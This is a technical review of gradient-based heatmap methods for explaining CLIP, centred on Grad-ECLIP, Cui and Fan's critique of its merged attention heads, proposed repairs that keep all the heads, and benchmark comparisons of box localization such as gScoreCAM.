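| Features | Patch tokens, usually from the second-to-last block | Value vectors of the last attention layer |
| Channel weight | Gradient averaged over all patches | Gradient at the class token's attention output |
| Spatial weight | None | Rescaled query-key similarity |

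The matching score depends directly on the class token's attention output, so Grad-ECLIP can use the last block without getting zero gradients. Grad-ECLIP also avoids the cancellation that averaging over locations can cause.

Versions of Grad-CAM that take their channel weights from the class token must assume that a channel means the same thing in the class token as in a patch. In Grad-ECLIP this correspondence follows from the calculation, since channel $c$ of the attention output is a weighted sum of channel $c$ of the value vectors. This is probably the method's best theoretical argument for combining these features and weights.

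The attention layer computes the value vectors from normalized tokens, so using them also removes the advantage that Grad-CAM can give patches with very long feature vectors.

MaskCLIP uses the same value vectors, yet Zhao and colleagues found its maps noisier. The formulas suggest a possible reason. Suppose that the later layers were exactly linear and turned the value vector $v_i$ into a vector $p_i$ in the space of the embeddings. With $t$ and $u$ for the text and image embeddings divided by their lengths, the two methods would compute, before any spatial weight,

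$$\text{MaskCLIP:}\quad \frac{t \cdot p_i}{\lVert p_i \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{Grad-ECLIP:}\quad \frac{t \cdot p_i - S\,(u \cdot p_i)}{\lVert F_I \rVert}$$

Grad-ECLIP subtracts part of a patch's similarity to the whole image from its similarity to the text. Suppose the matching score is 0.3 and all the vectors $p_i$ have length 1. A dog patch has a dot product of 0.4 with the text embedding and 0.6 with the image embedding, while a wall patch has 0.2 and 0.8. MaskCLIP gives the wall half as much heat as the dog. In Grad-ECLIP, the dog gets 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.22 and the wall gets 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.04, up to a common factor, so ReLU sets the wall to zero. If real background patches resemble this one, the subtraction could remove heat from the background even without the spatial weights.

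### The number of layers

The derivation allows a separate map for each attention layer, and the program can add them up. Zhao and colleagues tested how many layers to include, for image maps and for the word maps that they make from the text encoder. On COCO's validation images and captions, they removed pixels or words in order of heat and measured how well CLIP could still match images with captions. Then they added pixels or words in the same order. The table gives the average accuracy while adding minus the average accuracy while removing, so higher is better:

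| Layers included | Image maps: finding the image | Image maps: finding the caption | Word maps: finding the image | Word maps: finding the caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.051 | −0.006 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| 4 | −0.044 | −0.065 | 0.025 | 0.064 |
| 8 | −0.183 | −0.244 | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| 10 | −0.141 | −0.187 | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| 12 | −0.147 | −0.187 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

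Image maps were best with the last layer alone. Adding a second layer made them slightly worse, and using four or more made them much worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that earlier layers contain less information about meaning and add noise. Word maps improved with up to eight layers and got worse with more.

The result for images seems to conflict with Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that the last four attention layers all matter. The spatial weights could explain this. In the original network, each layer's attention weights add up to one, which limits how much the layer can contribute. The rescaled weights have no such limit, so if most of a layer's similarities are close to their maximum, its 196 patches can have a total weight of more than 100, and its map can outweigh the others. The table therefore shows that adding Grad-ECLIP's maps from earlier layers is harmful, but not that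 those layers are unimportant to the matching score.

For the word maps, Zhao and colleagues chose eight layers using the same COCO captions on which they later compared Grad-ECLIP with other methods. This gives Grad-ECLIP some advantage in that comparison. With one layer, it would have scored lower than GAE, which scored 0.006 for finding the image and 0.022 for finding the caption.

### One head or many

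Zhao and colleagues also made maps with the original heads. For a picture with a dog and a car, the multi-head map highlighted the named object and some of its surroundings, while the single-head map highlighted mainly the object. They then made a map for each of the 12 heads. These maps highlighted different regions, and several did not focus on the named object.

They suggest that the separate heads preserve different kinds of information and help the model encode context. In their view, a single softmax over all the channels selects the most important information, so the map shows the model's attention to the named object. But the original CLIP computes its score with all 12 heads. If some of them add information about the road around the car, the matching score for "car" may depend partly on the road, and a map that leaves the road out would be cleaner but less faithful. The paper compares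 the maps only by eye and doesn't measure cleanness or faithfulness.

### ResNet encoders

CLIP's ResNets end with an attention pooling layer, so Grad-ECLIP can treat it like the last attention layer of a transformer, with the average of the grid in place of the class token. The program takes the gradient at the pooling layer's output and computes the spatial weights from the query and the keys.

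The derivation suits these ResNet encoders better than it suits the transformers Zhao and colleagues designed it for. A ResNet has only one attention layer, so the map leaves out no others. The path from that layer to the embedding is also linear, with no MLP or layer normalization, and only the final cosine is nonlinear. Merging the heads and replacing the softmax are still approximations.

Grad-ECLIP can also distinguish the two dogs from the earlier example, which look identical but receive very different amounts of attention. Suppose the left dog has a similarity of 6, the right one has 2, and the lowest value in the grid is 0. Softmax gives the left dog about 55 times the right one's weight. Grad-CAM gives both dogs the same heat. Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights of 1 and 0.33 make the left dog three times as hot, which ranks the dogs correctly but greatly understates the difference in attention.

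The bottom right corner of the grid always attracts a lot of attention in CLIP's ResNets, which could cause problems for Grad-ECLIP. If the merged head also favors that corner, the corner's spatial weight will be close to 1 in every picture, and the corner will light up whenever its value vector supports the text. Zhao and colleagues show a few maps from ResNet-50 but give no measurements for ResNets.

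Bu and Gandelsman built their own map from the exact sum over heads and locations by comparing each location's contribution with the text embedding. They multiplied it by a second map, based on selected pairs of channels and attention heads, because the two maps had different weaknesses. Their method improved on earlier training-free methods by a relative 15 percent at outlining objects with CLIP's ResNets. It keeps the original heads and attention weights, which again suggests that a good map doesn't require replacing them.

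### Word importance

The same calculation works for the text encoder, which is also a transformer. CLIP takes the text embedding from the token that marks the end of the sentence, so this token replaces the class token in the calculation. Its query and the words' keys give the spatial weights, and the gradient of the matching score with respect to its attention output gives the channel weights. The program adds up the maps from the last eight layers and assigns each token's heatmap value to the word it came from.

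The cosine is symmetric in the two embeddings, so its gradient with respect to the text embedding is $(u - S\,t)/\lVert F_T \rVert$. Word importance therefore depends on the image, just as the image map depends on the text. For a picture with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", the most important words were "dog" and "frisbee", and the image map highlighted both. For a picture from the web, the order of importance was "cowboy", "horses" and "desert".

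Word maps can help explain an unexpected image map. In a computer-generated scene of simple objects, the image map for "left red thing" hardly differed from the one for "red", and "red" was the dominant word in the word map. Most of the importance in "small cube" was on "cube". The maps suggest that CLIP made little use of position and size in these cases, though they come from the same method and could share its errors.

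Zhao and colleagues then averaged the importance of each of the 1,000 most frequent words in COCO's validation captions and compared these averages with human ratings of how concrete each word is, on a scale from 1 to 5. More concrete words tended to be more important, and concreteness accounted for 32 percent of the variation in importance between words. Part of this may be due to the difference between nouns like "dog" and function words like "with", since the analysis covered all kinds of words together.

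They also checked whether concrete words were important merely because they were common in the training data, and found no clear relationship between importance and frequency. But CLIP's training set is not public, so they counted words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Word frequencies can be quite different in image captions, so the question remains partly open.

### Models with a different path to the score

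Grad-ECLIP requires a nearly linear path from the attention output to the score. Zhao and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ViT classifier, using the class score as the target. The maps highlighted the named objects, with some background noise. The method also worked with BLIP, another vision-language model with separate encoders. For a photograph of a tench paired with the fish's name, BLIP's map highlighted the fins, while CLIP's highlighted the body.

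ALBEF, by contrast, has further attention layers after its encoders to combine image and text features. Zhao and colleagues say their method does not directly apply there, because the last attention output no longer has a linear relationship with the final embedding. ALBEF's cross-attention also passes information from individual image patches to the words, so a map based only on the image encoder's class token would miss information that can reach the score without passing through that token.

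### Running time

On an RTX 3090 graphics card, Grad-ECLIP took an average of 0.0165 seconds per image, from loading the image and text into CLIP to producing the finished map. Grad-CAM took 0.0114 seconds and GAE 0.0228 seconds. RISE, which scores many randomly masked copies of the image, took 6.24 seconds, nearly 380 times as long as Grad-ECLIP. Grad-ECLIP's backward pass adds little time because it stops at the last attention layer instead of continuing to the input.

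Zhao and colleagues did not time gScoreCAM, but its hundreds of forward passes would make it much slower than Grad-ECLIP on the same hardware. The gap would widen with several texts for one image, because Grad-ECLIP's value vectors and spatial weights don't depend on the text. A program can store and reuse them, computing only a new text embedding and new channel weights for each additional text.

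## The dispute over Grad-ECLIP's single-head attention

To draw an image map, Grad-ECLIP runs CLIP's last attention layer with one head instead of the original 12 or more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, so the dispute is only about what it means for the maps. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Yongjin Cui and Xiaohui Fan of Zhejiang University argue that the maps explain a different and much worse model than CLIP. They wrote the critique after reviewers repeatedly asked them to compare their own attention-based methods with Grad-ECLIP.

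### The damage to CLIP's accuracy

Cui and Fan classified 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2 with the original CLIP and with three versions in which they had merged attention heads. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the five with the highest scores.

| Layers with merged heads | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.90 | 83.39 |
| Last layer of the image encoder | 2.22 | 5.23 |
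| Last layer of the text encoder | 51.93 | 80.50 |
| Last eight layers of the text encoder | 31.29 | 57.38 |

Grad-ECLIP's image maps come from the version with 2.22 percent accuracy, and its word maps come from the version with 31.29 percent. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1 percent.

Cui and Fan also tested two images with their matching texts. In the original CLIP, the correct pairs had cosines of 0.291 and 0.351, and the mismatched pairs had 0.163 and 0.141. With merged heads, both correct pairs fell to about 0.175, while the second image's cosine with the first image's text rose to 0.225, so it matched that text better than its own.

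Merging heads did less damage in the last text layer, where it caused a drop of only four points. The image encoder may be affected more because its merged softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches. The class token then receives little more than those patches' value vectors, instead of a different mixture from each head.

### The gradient of the attention weights

Cui and Fan also prove that Grad-ECLIP's map without the spatial weight is the gradient of the matching score with respect to the attention weights. They use matrix traces, but the chain rule is enough. In a layer with one head, channel $c$ of the class token's attention output is $o_c = \sum_i a_i v_{ic}$, so its derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $v_{ic}$. Therefore

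$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i} = \sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,\frac{\partial o_c}{\partial a_i} = \sum_c w_c v_{ic}$$

The right-hand side is what Grad-ECLIP computes for patch $i$ before it applies the spatial weight and the ReLU. If this sum is 2 for a patch, raising the patch's attention weight by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Cui and Fan's version, Attention-ECLIP, uses this gradient directly and skips the sum over channels. In their tests, its results differed from Grad-ECLIP's by at most 0.6 percentage points, which they attribute to rounding, randomness and small differences in the code.

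The proof connects Grad-ECLIP to GAE, which also uses the gradient of the attention weights. But GAE multiplies that gradient by the attention weights and combines all the layers, so the two methods can produce very different maps.

Cui and Fan conclude more broadly that methods based on intermediate features are a variant of those based on attention. The identity supports this only for methods that weight value vectors by the gradient at the attention output. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM on patch tokens, for example, which averages gradients over the patches. The identity also isn't evidence against merging the heads, because it holds in every head of the original model.

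### Does a map have to come from the original model?

Cui and Fan propose two principles that any explanation should satisfy. One is that it should be faithful to the original model. Their case against Grad-ECLIP on this point has four steps:

1. Grad-ECLIP computes its maps on a version of CLIP with merged heads.
2. That version performs far worse than CLIP.
3. A map computed on one model explains that model.
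4. If the map also explained CLIP, two very different models would share one explanation, which is absurd.

The first two steps are true, but the fourth is not true in general, because two models can have very different accuracy and identical maps. If we added 1 to CLIP's cosine for the text "dog" on every image, CLIP would label every image a dog, and its accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes would fall to 0.1 percent. But adding a constant doesn't change any derivative, so every gradient-based map of a cosine would stay the same.

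Merging the heads does more than add a constant, so the example doesn't justify Grad-ECLIP's approach. It does show that accuracy is the wrong measure of whether two models can share a heatmap. A more relevant test is whether their scores depend on the same parts of the image.

Cui and Fan allow exceptions to the third step. They accept that a method may explain a model through a substitute if training has made the substitute perform about as well as the original. Grad-ECLIP instead reuses CLIP's parameters in a changed architecture without retraining. Cui and Fan also warn that even a substitute with similar performance can mislead if it reaches its answers in a different way.

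Grad-ECLIP's channel weights are supposed to match the gradient of CLIP's score, but the derivation gives no reason to expect the merged version's gradient to be close to that gradient. Given this objection, Grad-ECLIP still has to show that the two are close.

### Does a map have to match the model's performance?

The other principle is that an explanation should reflect how well the model performs, which Cui and Fan consider an important purpose of explanation. They therefore find it unreasonable that the map neatly highlights the named object when the merged version gives a correct pair a low score. They say they have also used this principle to identify two other attention-based methods as wrong.

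As a general test, this would reject correct explanations. A classifier that uses only the dog's pixels but always gets the breed wrong has an accuracy of zero, yet a faithful map of its scores would still highlight the dog. A classifier can also be right for the wrong reason, like the one that recognized horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Rescaling can also make even a faithful map of a low score look bright.

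A weaker version of the principle is more reasonable. If a change to the model makes the score stop depending on the dog, the heat map should stop highlighting the dog. Applying this to the merged version would require hiding the dog and checking whether the score still falls. Cui and Fan report the low scores but no such check.

They think the maps look good because Grad-ECLIP relies mostly on the gradient. In their view, the attention weights show where the layer currently attends, and the gradient shows where it should attend to raise the score. Grad-ECLIP replaces the softmax weights with much more even ones, so the gradient largely determines its maps. If they are right, the maps show attention that would raise the text's score but that the merged model does not have.

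To illustrate this, Cui and Fan froze everything in the merged version except the last layer's attention weights, which they repeatedly adjusted to raise the matching score. As the score rose, the product of the attention weights and their gradient, which they prefer as an explanation, came to highlight the object, while Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights stayed the same.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Each update adds attention where the gradient is high, so their product tends to concentrate there by arithmetic alone. The spatial weights could not have changed, because Grad-ECLIP computes them from the queries and keys, which the experiment held fixed. In normal operation, CLIP also computes its attention weights from the queries and keys, so changing these would affect both the attention weights and the spatial weights.

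There is also a problem with reading the gradient as a guide to where the model should look. Softmax weights must add up to one, so more attention to one patch means less for the others. Write $g_i$ for the sum $\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$ and $s_i$ for patch $i$'s scaled dot product before the softmax. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = a_i\Big(g_i - \sum_j a_j g_j\Big)$$

If a patch has $g_i = 0.5$ and the attention-weighted average is 2, more attention to that patch would lower the score. Grad-ECLIP still gives the patch positive heat unless its spatial weight is zero.

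But Cui and Fan are right that sensitivity differs from contribution, as the earlier three-patch example showed. The two would still differ with all the heads kept separate, so this is an objection more to the looser spatial weights than to merging the heads.

### Where merging affects the map

Only the last block of the image encoder changes, so it receives the same tokens as before. It computes the same queries, keys and values from them. What differs is how it mixes the values. In the original, each channel uses the attention weights of its own head, and in the merged version all the channels share one set:

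$$o_c^{\text{original}} = \sum_i a_i^{h(c)} v_{ic}, \qquad o_c^{\text{merged}} = \sum_i a_i v_{ic}$$

Here $h(c)$ is the head that channel $c$ belongs to. The map contains the value vectors but not the output $o$ itself, so merging can affect the channel weights only by changing the point at which the gradient is evaluated. If everything after the attention were linear and the score were a plain dot product, the gradient would be the same at every point, and merging would not affect the channel weights.

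The cosine is not linear, but at the image embedding its gradient changes less than one might expect. That gradient is $(t - S\,u)/\lVert F_I \rVert$, and the normalized text embedding $t$ is the same in both versions. Write $S'$ for the score after merging. However the image embedding has moved, the cosine between the old and new gradients is at least

$$\sqrt{1-S^2}\,\sqrt{1-S'^2} - S S'$$

For the first correct pair in Cui and Fan's example, with scores of 0.291 and 0.176, this is 0.942 − 0.051 ≈ 0.89, and for the second it is 0.86. The gradient keeps roughly the same direction even though accuracy collapses, because classification depends on small differences between the cosines of 1,000 texts, while the gradient for one text consists mostly of that text's own embedding.

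But even a small turn can matter for the map, because patches may resemble the image embedding more than the text. In the earlier comparison with MaskCLIP, the dog patch had a heat of 0.22 and the wall patch had −0.04. If the matching score fell from 0.3 to 0.175 and nothing else changed, the dog patch would have a heat of 0.4 − 0.175 × 0.6 = 0.295, and the wall patch would go from no heat to 0.2 − 0.175 × 0.8 = 0.06, about a fifth of the dog's.

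The gradient then passes back through the last MLP and layer normalization. Their derivatives also depend on the class token's state, so the difference can grow. CLIP's ResNets have no MLP or layer normalization after attention pooling. The critique may therefore apply less strongly to Grad-ECLIP's channel weights in those models, though Cui and Fan tested only the merging of transformer layers.

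The argument that the values stay the same does not hold for word maps. Grad-ECLIP merges the heads in eight successive text layers, so from the second of these onward, the earlier merges alter each layer's input tokens and therefore its queries, keys and values.

### Keeping all the heads

A simple fix is to compute Grad-ECLIP's image maps with unmodified CLIP instead of the damaged model. A program can compute the spatial weight from the original queries and keys, because the dot product of the full query and key is the sum of the heads' separate dot products. It can then take the gradient at the concatenated output of all the heads and use the published formula for the rest. Any remaining difference from the published map would be due to where each program takes the gradient.

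A fuller repair also gives each head its own spatial weights. Starting from the linear approximation $\sum_c w_c o_c$ and grouping the channels by head gives

$$\sum_c w_c o_c = \sum_i \sum_h a_i^h g_i^h, \qquad g_i^h = \sum_{c \in h} w_c v_{ic} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i^h}$$

and therefore the map

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_i^h g_i^h\Big)$$

The weight $\lambda_i^h$ can be the head's own softmax weight $a_i^h$ or that head's query-key similarities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If every head uses the same $\lambda_i$, the formula reduces to the simple repair.

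Consider a layer with two heads of one channel each, and ignore all but two patches. For the dog patch, $g$ is 2 in the first head and 1 in the second. For the wall patch, it is 0 and 2. The first head gives the dog 0.9 of its attention and the wall 0.1, and the second head does the reverse. With separate softmax weights, the heats are

$$\text{dog: } 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9, \qquad \text{wall: } 0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$$

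If we add the two heads' dot products, the differences between the patches cancel and both patches get the same weight. The dog's total is then 3 and the wall's is 2, so the dog stands out more. This fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that the multi-head map included more of the object's surroundings.

With softmax weights, the map that keeps all the heads is close to the last layer's term in GAE. The main difference is that GAE sets negative gradients to zero in each head before adding the heads, while this formula adds the heads first. Keeping all the heads and the softmax weights follows the layer's computation most closely, but it also brings back the sparse attention that Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid. Rescaling each head separately avoids the sparseness but can exaggerate small differences in attention.

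*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) presents a closely related method that uses the gradient of the attention weights, without the weights themselves, as the explanation. It keeps the original heads, sets negative gradients to zero and averages over heads, tokens and layers. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, its maps had a mean intersection over union of 58.7 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for GAE, so a good map evidently doesn't require merged heads. The supplement to the conference version, *LeGrad* (2025), reports that register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch, had almost no positive gradient. LeGrad leaves the network intact, but it computes its gradients from a separate score at each layer, not from CLIP's own matching score, and so doesn't explain the latter. Each layer's score compares the average of that layer's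 tokens with the text.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Cui and Fan report a direct test of the head change, which would compare the published map with the simple repair on a few thousand images, using the same texts and spatial weights. Merging the heads would be an odd but harmless shortcut if the maps were nearly identical. Otherwise, there would be better reason to trust the repaired map as a description of CLIP.

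### Normalized keys

Cui and Fan also object to how Grad-ECLIP computes the spatial weight. The published formula only rescales the dot products of the query and keys, which keeps the patches in the same order. But the algorithm that Cui and Fan attribute to Grad-ECLIP first divides the query and every key by its length. Rescaling cancels the effect of dividing the query, but dividing the keys can reverse the order, because a long key loses the advantage that its length gives it in CLIP's own attention.

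Their example uses the query $q = (1, 0)$ and the keys $k_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $k_2 = (1.414, 1.414)$, which have lengths of 1 and 2:

| | $k_1$ | $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the query | 0.8 | 1.414 |
| Softmax weight | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Published formula | 0 | 1 |
| Dot product after normalization | 0.8 | 0.707 |
| Algorithm with normalization | 1 | 0 |

The patch with the higher attention weight therefore gets a spatial weight of zero. Cui and Fan give $k_1$ as about 8.60 instead of 1, which is impossible after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. They probably forgot to subtract the minimum in the numerator, since 0.8 / (0.8 − 0.707) is about 8.60. The error doesn't affect their conclusion about the order.

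With normalization, the spatial weight measures only how well the directions of the query and key agree, so it is no longer the looser version of CLIP's attention that Zhao and colleagues describe. How often normalization changes the order in real images depends on how much the keys' lengths vary, and Cui and Fan give no figures for that. Zhao and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the normalization. The conference page for *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* links to the official code, and anyone reproducing the maps should follow the code where it differs from the formula.

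### Testing the map on unmodified CLIP

Zhao and colleagues explained why they used one head before the critique appeared, and they don't appear to have published a reply. Their paper does contain part of a possible reply, since they acknowledge that no heatmap is perfectly faithful and recommend choosing the method that does best in tests of faithfulness.

Such tests can use any heatmap, even one that doesn't come from the model under test. One hides the regions the heatmap ranks highest and sees how the original CLIP's score changes. Cui and Fan's tests of this kind start from an accuracy of about 71 percent, so they must have run on CLIP with its heads intact. If a map from the merged version reliably shows which regions matter to the original, it is useful no matter how the program made it.

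Success in such a test can show that the highlighted pixels matter, but it would not justify the derivation, because it can't show that the gradients and attention weights behind the map describe how CLIP used those pixels. A person's hand-drawn outline of the dog might also do well, although it contains no information about CLIP.

The result can also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) used 6,000 explanations to compare explanation methods on a vision transformer, with hidden pixels replaced in nine different ways. When the test removed the most important pixels first, the ranking of the methods depended so much on the replacement that the paper calls the test unreliable. The ranking was slightly more stable when the test added pixels to an empty image. The transformer was an ordinary classifier, but the same problem could affect a comparison between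 Grad-ECLIP's published maps and maps that keep all the heads.

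## How well the maps locate objects

Localization tests compare heatmaps with hand-drawn labels, either boxes around objects or exact outlines, called masks. Each test needs a rule for converting the heatmap into something comparable with the labels, and the choice of rule can change which method scores best. Chen and colleagues tested gScoreCAM with boxes, and Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP with masks.

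### From heatmap to box

On COCO and on PartImageNet, a dataset with labelled parts of objects, Chen and colleagues measured box accuracy. The appendix to *gScoreCAM* describes how the program gets a box from a heatmap:

1. Enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image.
2. Choose a threshold with Otsu's method and mark every pixel above it.
3. Draw the smallest upright box around each connected region of marked pixels.
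4. Keep the largest box.

Otsu's method finds the threshold that best separates the pixels into hot and cold groups. It maximizes $n_1 n_0 (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of pixels in the two groups and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are their mean heats. For six pixels with heats of 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, it puts the first two in the hot group. It sets a new threshold for every map and doesn't use the labels.

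A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box is at least 0.5, and box accuracy is the share of correct boxes. A predicted box fails if it contains the whole labelled box but has more than twice its area, or if it is the same size but shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

The rule can also penalize a good map. If two dogs of the same size stand side by side, a map for "dog" should highlight both, and the two regions may merge. A box around both dogs has an IoU of 0.5 with each dog's own box if the dogs' boxes touch, and less if there is a gap between them.

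For ImageNet-v2, Chen and colleagues used a different measure, MaxBoxAccV2, from the work of Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. It applies one threshold $\tau$ to all the maps, and picks the one that gives the best result on the labels. It does this separately for three required overlaps $\delta$ and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAccV2} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{\delta \in \{0.3,\, 0.5,\, 0.7\}} \max_\tau \, \mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta)$$

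A method whose best accuracies at the three overlaps are 80, 60 and 30 percent scores 56.7 percent, their average. Choe and colleagues' version also considers every box a map produces, not just the largest. Scores on ImageNet-v2 and COCO are therefore on different scales, in addition to being measured on different pictures.

### The gScoreCAM benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested the maps on COCO's validation images, the 4,598 test images of PartImageNet, and the 10,000 ImageNet-v2 images for which Choe and colleagues had drawn boxes. The text was just the class name, or the class name followed by the part, such as "bird head". Results in the table are for RN50x16 unless marked otherwise.

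| | ImageNet-v2 (%) | COCO (%) | PartImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 |
| xGradCAM | 24.24 | 5.60 | 2.93 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.15 | 9.68 | 6.57 |
| LayerCAM | 43.70 | 9.19 | 12.42 |
| GroupCAM | 50.85 | 13.06 | 6.16 |
| RISE | 41.39 | 7.26 | 8.69 |
| ScoreCAM | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 |
| gScoreCAM | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 |
| GAE (ViT-B/32) | 47.79 | 12.82 | 11.80 |
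| gScoreCAM (ViT-B/32) | 45.26 | 12.73 | 10.67 |

ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM are the most accurate methods on all three datasets. gScoreCAM's accuracy is about 1.8 times Grad-CAM's on COCO and 1.5 times on the other two. It still gets about four out of five boxes wrong on COCO.

Two of the weaker methods, LayerCAM and xGradCAM, help show why Grad-CAM does poorly, because they keep some of the spatial information it discards. LayerCAM multiplies each feature by its own derivative, if positive, instead of by the average derivative over the grid. xGradCAM does average, but gives more weight to locations where a channel is strong. LayerCAM is still worse than Grad-CAM on COCO, and xGradCAM is worse on all three datasets, so on CLIP's ResNets, undoing the averaging doesn't by itself produce better boxes. One possible reason is that the pooling layer always gives a lot of attention to the bottom right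 corner of the grid. A location's derivatives grow with its attention weights, so methods that keep them may highlight that corner too strongly. GroupCAM, which scores masks made from groups of channels, did better than Grad-CAM on two of the three datasets.

Chen and colleagues tested gScoreCAM on RN50x16 and GAE on ViT-B/32, so their conclusion that gScoreCAM is far more accurate needs care. The average COCO object covers 4.9 percent of the image, which is about seven cells of RN50x16's 12 × 12 grid but only two or three of ViT-B/32's 7 × 7 grid. When both methods run on ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM has no advantage over GAE on any of the three datasets.

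A coarse grid is not the whole explanation, though. RN50x4 has a 9 × 9 grid, on which the average COCO object covers about four cells, and gScoreCAM did slightly better there than on RN50x16:

| RN50x4 | ImageNet-v2 (%) | COCO (%) | PartImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.61 | 9.86 | 9.60 |
| ScoreCAM | 57.99 | 21.31 | 15.39 |
| gScoreCAM | 58.76 | 22.17 | 16.22 |

### A blob in the middle of the picture

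Photographers tend to put their subject in the center, so a map can locate many objects without using the picture at all. Choe and colleagues measured this with a heatmap that has the same round blob in the middle of every image. Because the threshold can be chosen freely, this amounts to drawing one centered box of the best possible size on all the images. This heatmap scored 52.5 percent on ImageNet.

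Chen and colleagues cite this figure as a baseline, though it is not strictly comparable with the benchmark scores. Choe and colleagues tested the blob on ImageNet's original validation images and only at an overlap of 0.5, while the benchmark scores come from ImageNet-v2 and average three overlaps. Grad-CAM, GAE and GroupCAM all score below the blob, which ignores the image, and gScoreCAM scores only four points above it. Grad-CAM is so far below 52.5 that it would probably score below the blob on any version of the test. gScoreCAM's four-point lead is too small to be sure of until someone runs the blob on the same images with the same measure. COCO and PartImageNet also lack a published blob baseline, but a fixed central box should do much worse there because the targets are small and often off-center.

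On the same test as the blob, the original class activation map scored between 61.1 and 65.3 percent with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Choe and colleagues also trained a simple network on ten images per class with labelled boxes, and it scored between 62.8 and 68.7 percent. Someone who only wants boxes and can label a few images per class may therefore get better results by training a detector than by reading boxes from heatmaps.

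They also prove that there is a limit to how well such maps can locate objects, even if each patch's heat is the exact probability that an image containing such a patch belongs to the class. A threshold can separate object from background only if every part of the object has at least as high a probability as every part of the background. Their example is a duck on a lake. Pictures of ducks show a lot of water and rarely show feet, so water may be better evidence for "duck" than feet are. Any threshold low enough to include the feet then also includes the lake. CLIP's matching score can also depend on evidence from the background, as with the water ouzel, and in those cases a heatmap has to be somewhat unfaithful to score well on localization.

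### Thresholds

The rule for choosing thresholds can change which method looks best. Choe and colleagues retested five methods that their inventors had presented as improvements on the original class activation map. With the same number of labelled images for tuning every method, and the best threshold for each, the most successful beat the original by only 0.2 points on average. Some of the five had mainly spread the heat over a larger area, which helps at a fixed threshold but doesn't necessarily give better boxes at the best threshold.

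Chen and colleagues checked for this problem on COCO. Instead of Otsu's method, they gave each method a single threshold, tuned on 100 training images per class:

| Box accuracy on COCO | Otsu's method (%) | Single threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 11.56 | 11.95 |
| ScoreCAM | 20.43 | 20.74 |
| gScoreCAM | 20.83 | 20.27 |
| GAE (ViT-B/32) | 12.82 | 13.33 |
| gScoreCAM (ViT-B/32) | 10.10 | 9.40 |

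Chen and colleagues call the differences trivial, which is true of the gap between Grad-CAM and the two masking methods, but ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM swap ranks. gScoreCAM's lead of 0.4 points with Otsu's method corresponds to about 60 of the 14,631 COCO samples in their breakdown by object size. Its lead on RN50x4 is just under one point on each dataset. The safest reading is that gScoreCAM locates objects about as well as ScoreCAM, in far less time.

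### Conflicting figures in the gScoreCAM paper

The appendix table with the two kinds of threshold doesn't entirely agree with the main benchmark. gScoreCAM on ViT-B/32 scores 12.73 percent in the main benchmark and 10.10 percent in the appendix. GroupCAM's scores differ more, at 13.06 and 4.52 percent, while Grad-CAM's are nearly the same, at 11.59 and 11.56 percent.

The lower figures are probably not misprints. The appendix's average over all the methods is correct only with 4.52 and 10.10. The results with a single threshold, 5.58 percent for GroupCAM and 9.40 percent for gScoreCAM on ViT-B/32, are also close to the lower figures. If GroupCAM had scored 13.06 percent, switching to a single threshold would have lowered its score by more than seven points, while no other method's score changed by more than 1.25. Chen and colleagues may have run the two sets of tests with different versions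 of their code, but they don't say so.

If the lower figures are right, GroupCAM falls from third place to last among the methods on RN50x16, and gScoreCAM is clearly worse than GAE on ViT-B/32 instead of level with it.

The paper has smaller errors too. In the main benchmark, xGradCAM scores 2.93 percent and Grad-CAM++ 6.57 percent on PartImageNet, but the table comparing the two ResNets reverses these values. The main benchmark is more likely to be right, because Grad-CAM++ beats xGradCAM in every other column of the two tables. ScoreCAM has 15.76 percent in one table and 15.67 in the other, presumably because two digits were swapped. The paper also says that COCO's validation set has 50,000 images, ten times the true number. None of these errors affects the main result, the large gap between Grad-CAM and the two methods that score masked images.

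### Small objects and crowded scenes

gScoreCAM did better than ScoreCAM on COCO and PartImageNet but not on ImageNet-v2. To find out why, Chen and colleagues grouped the images by the number of classes in them. They added labels from LVIS, which covers many more kinds of object than COCO, and kept only images with one object of each class. This left 1,150 samples with one to three classes, 2,790 with four to six and 874 with seven to nine. Every method's overlap fell as the number of classes rose, but gScoreCAM's fell least. With four or more classes, its median IoU was about 0.03 higher than ScoreCAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 higher than Grad-CAM's and GAE's.

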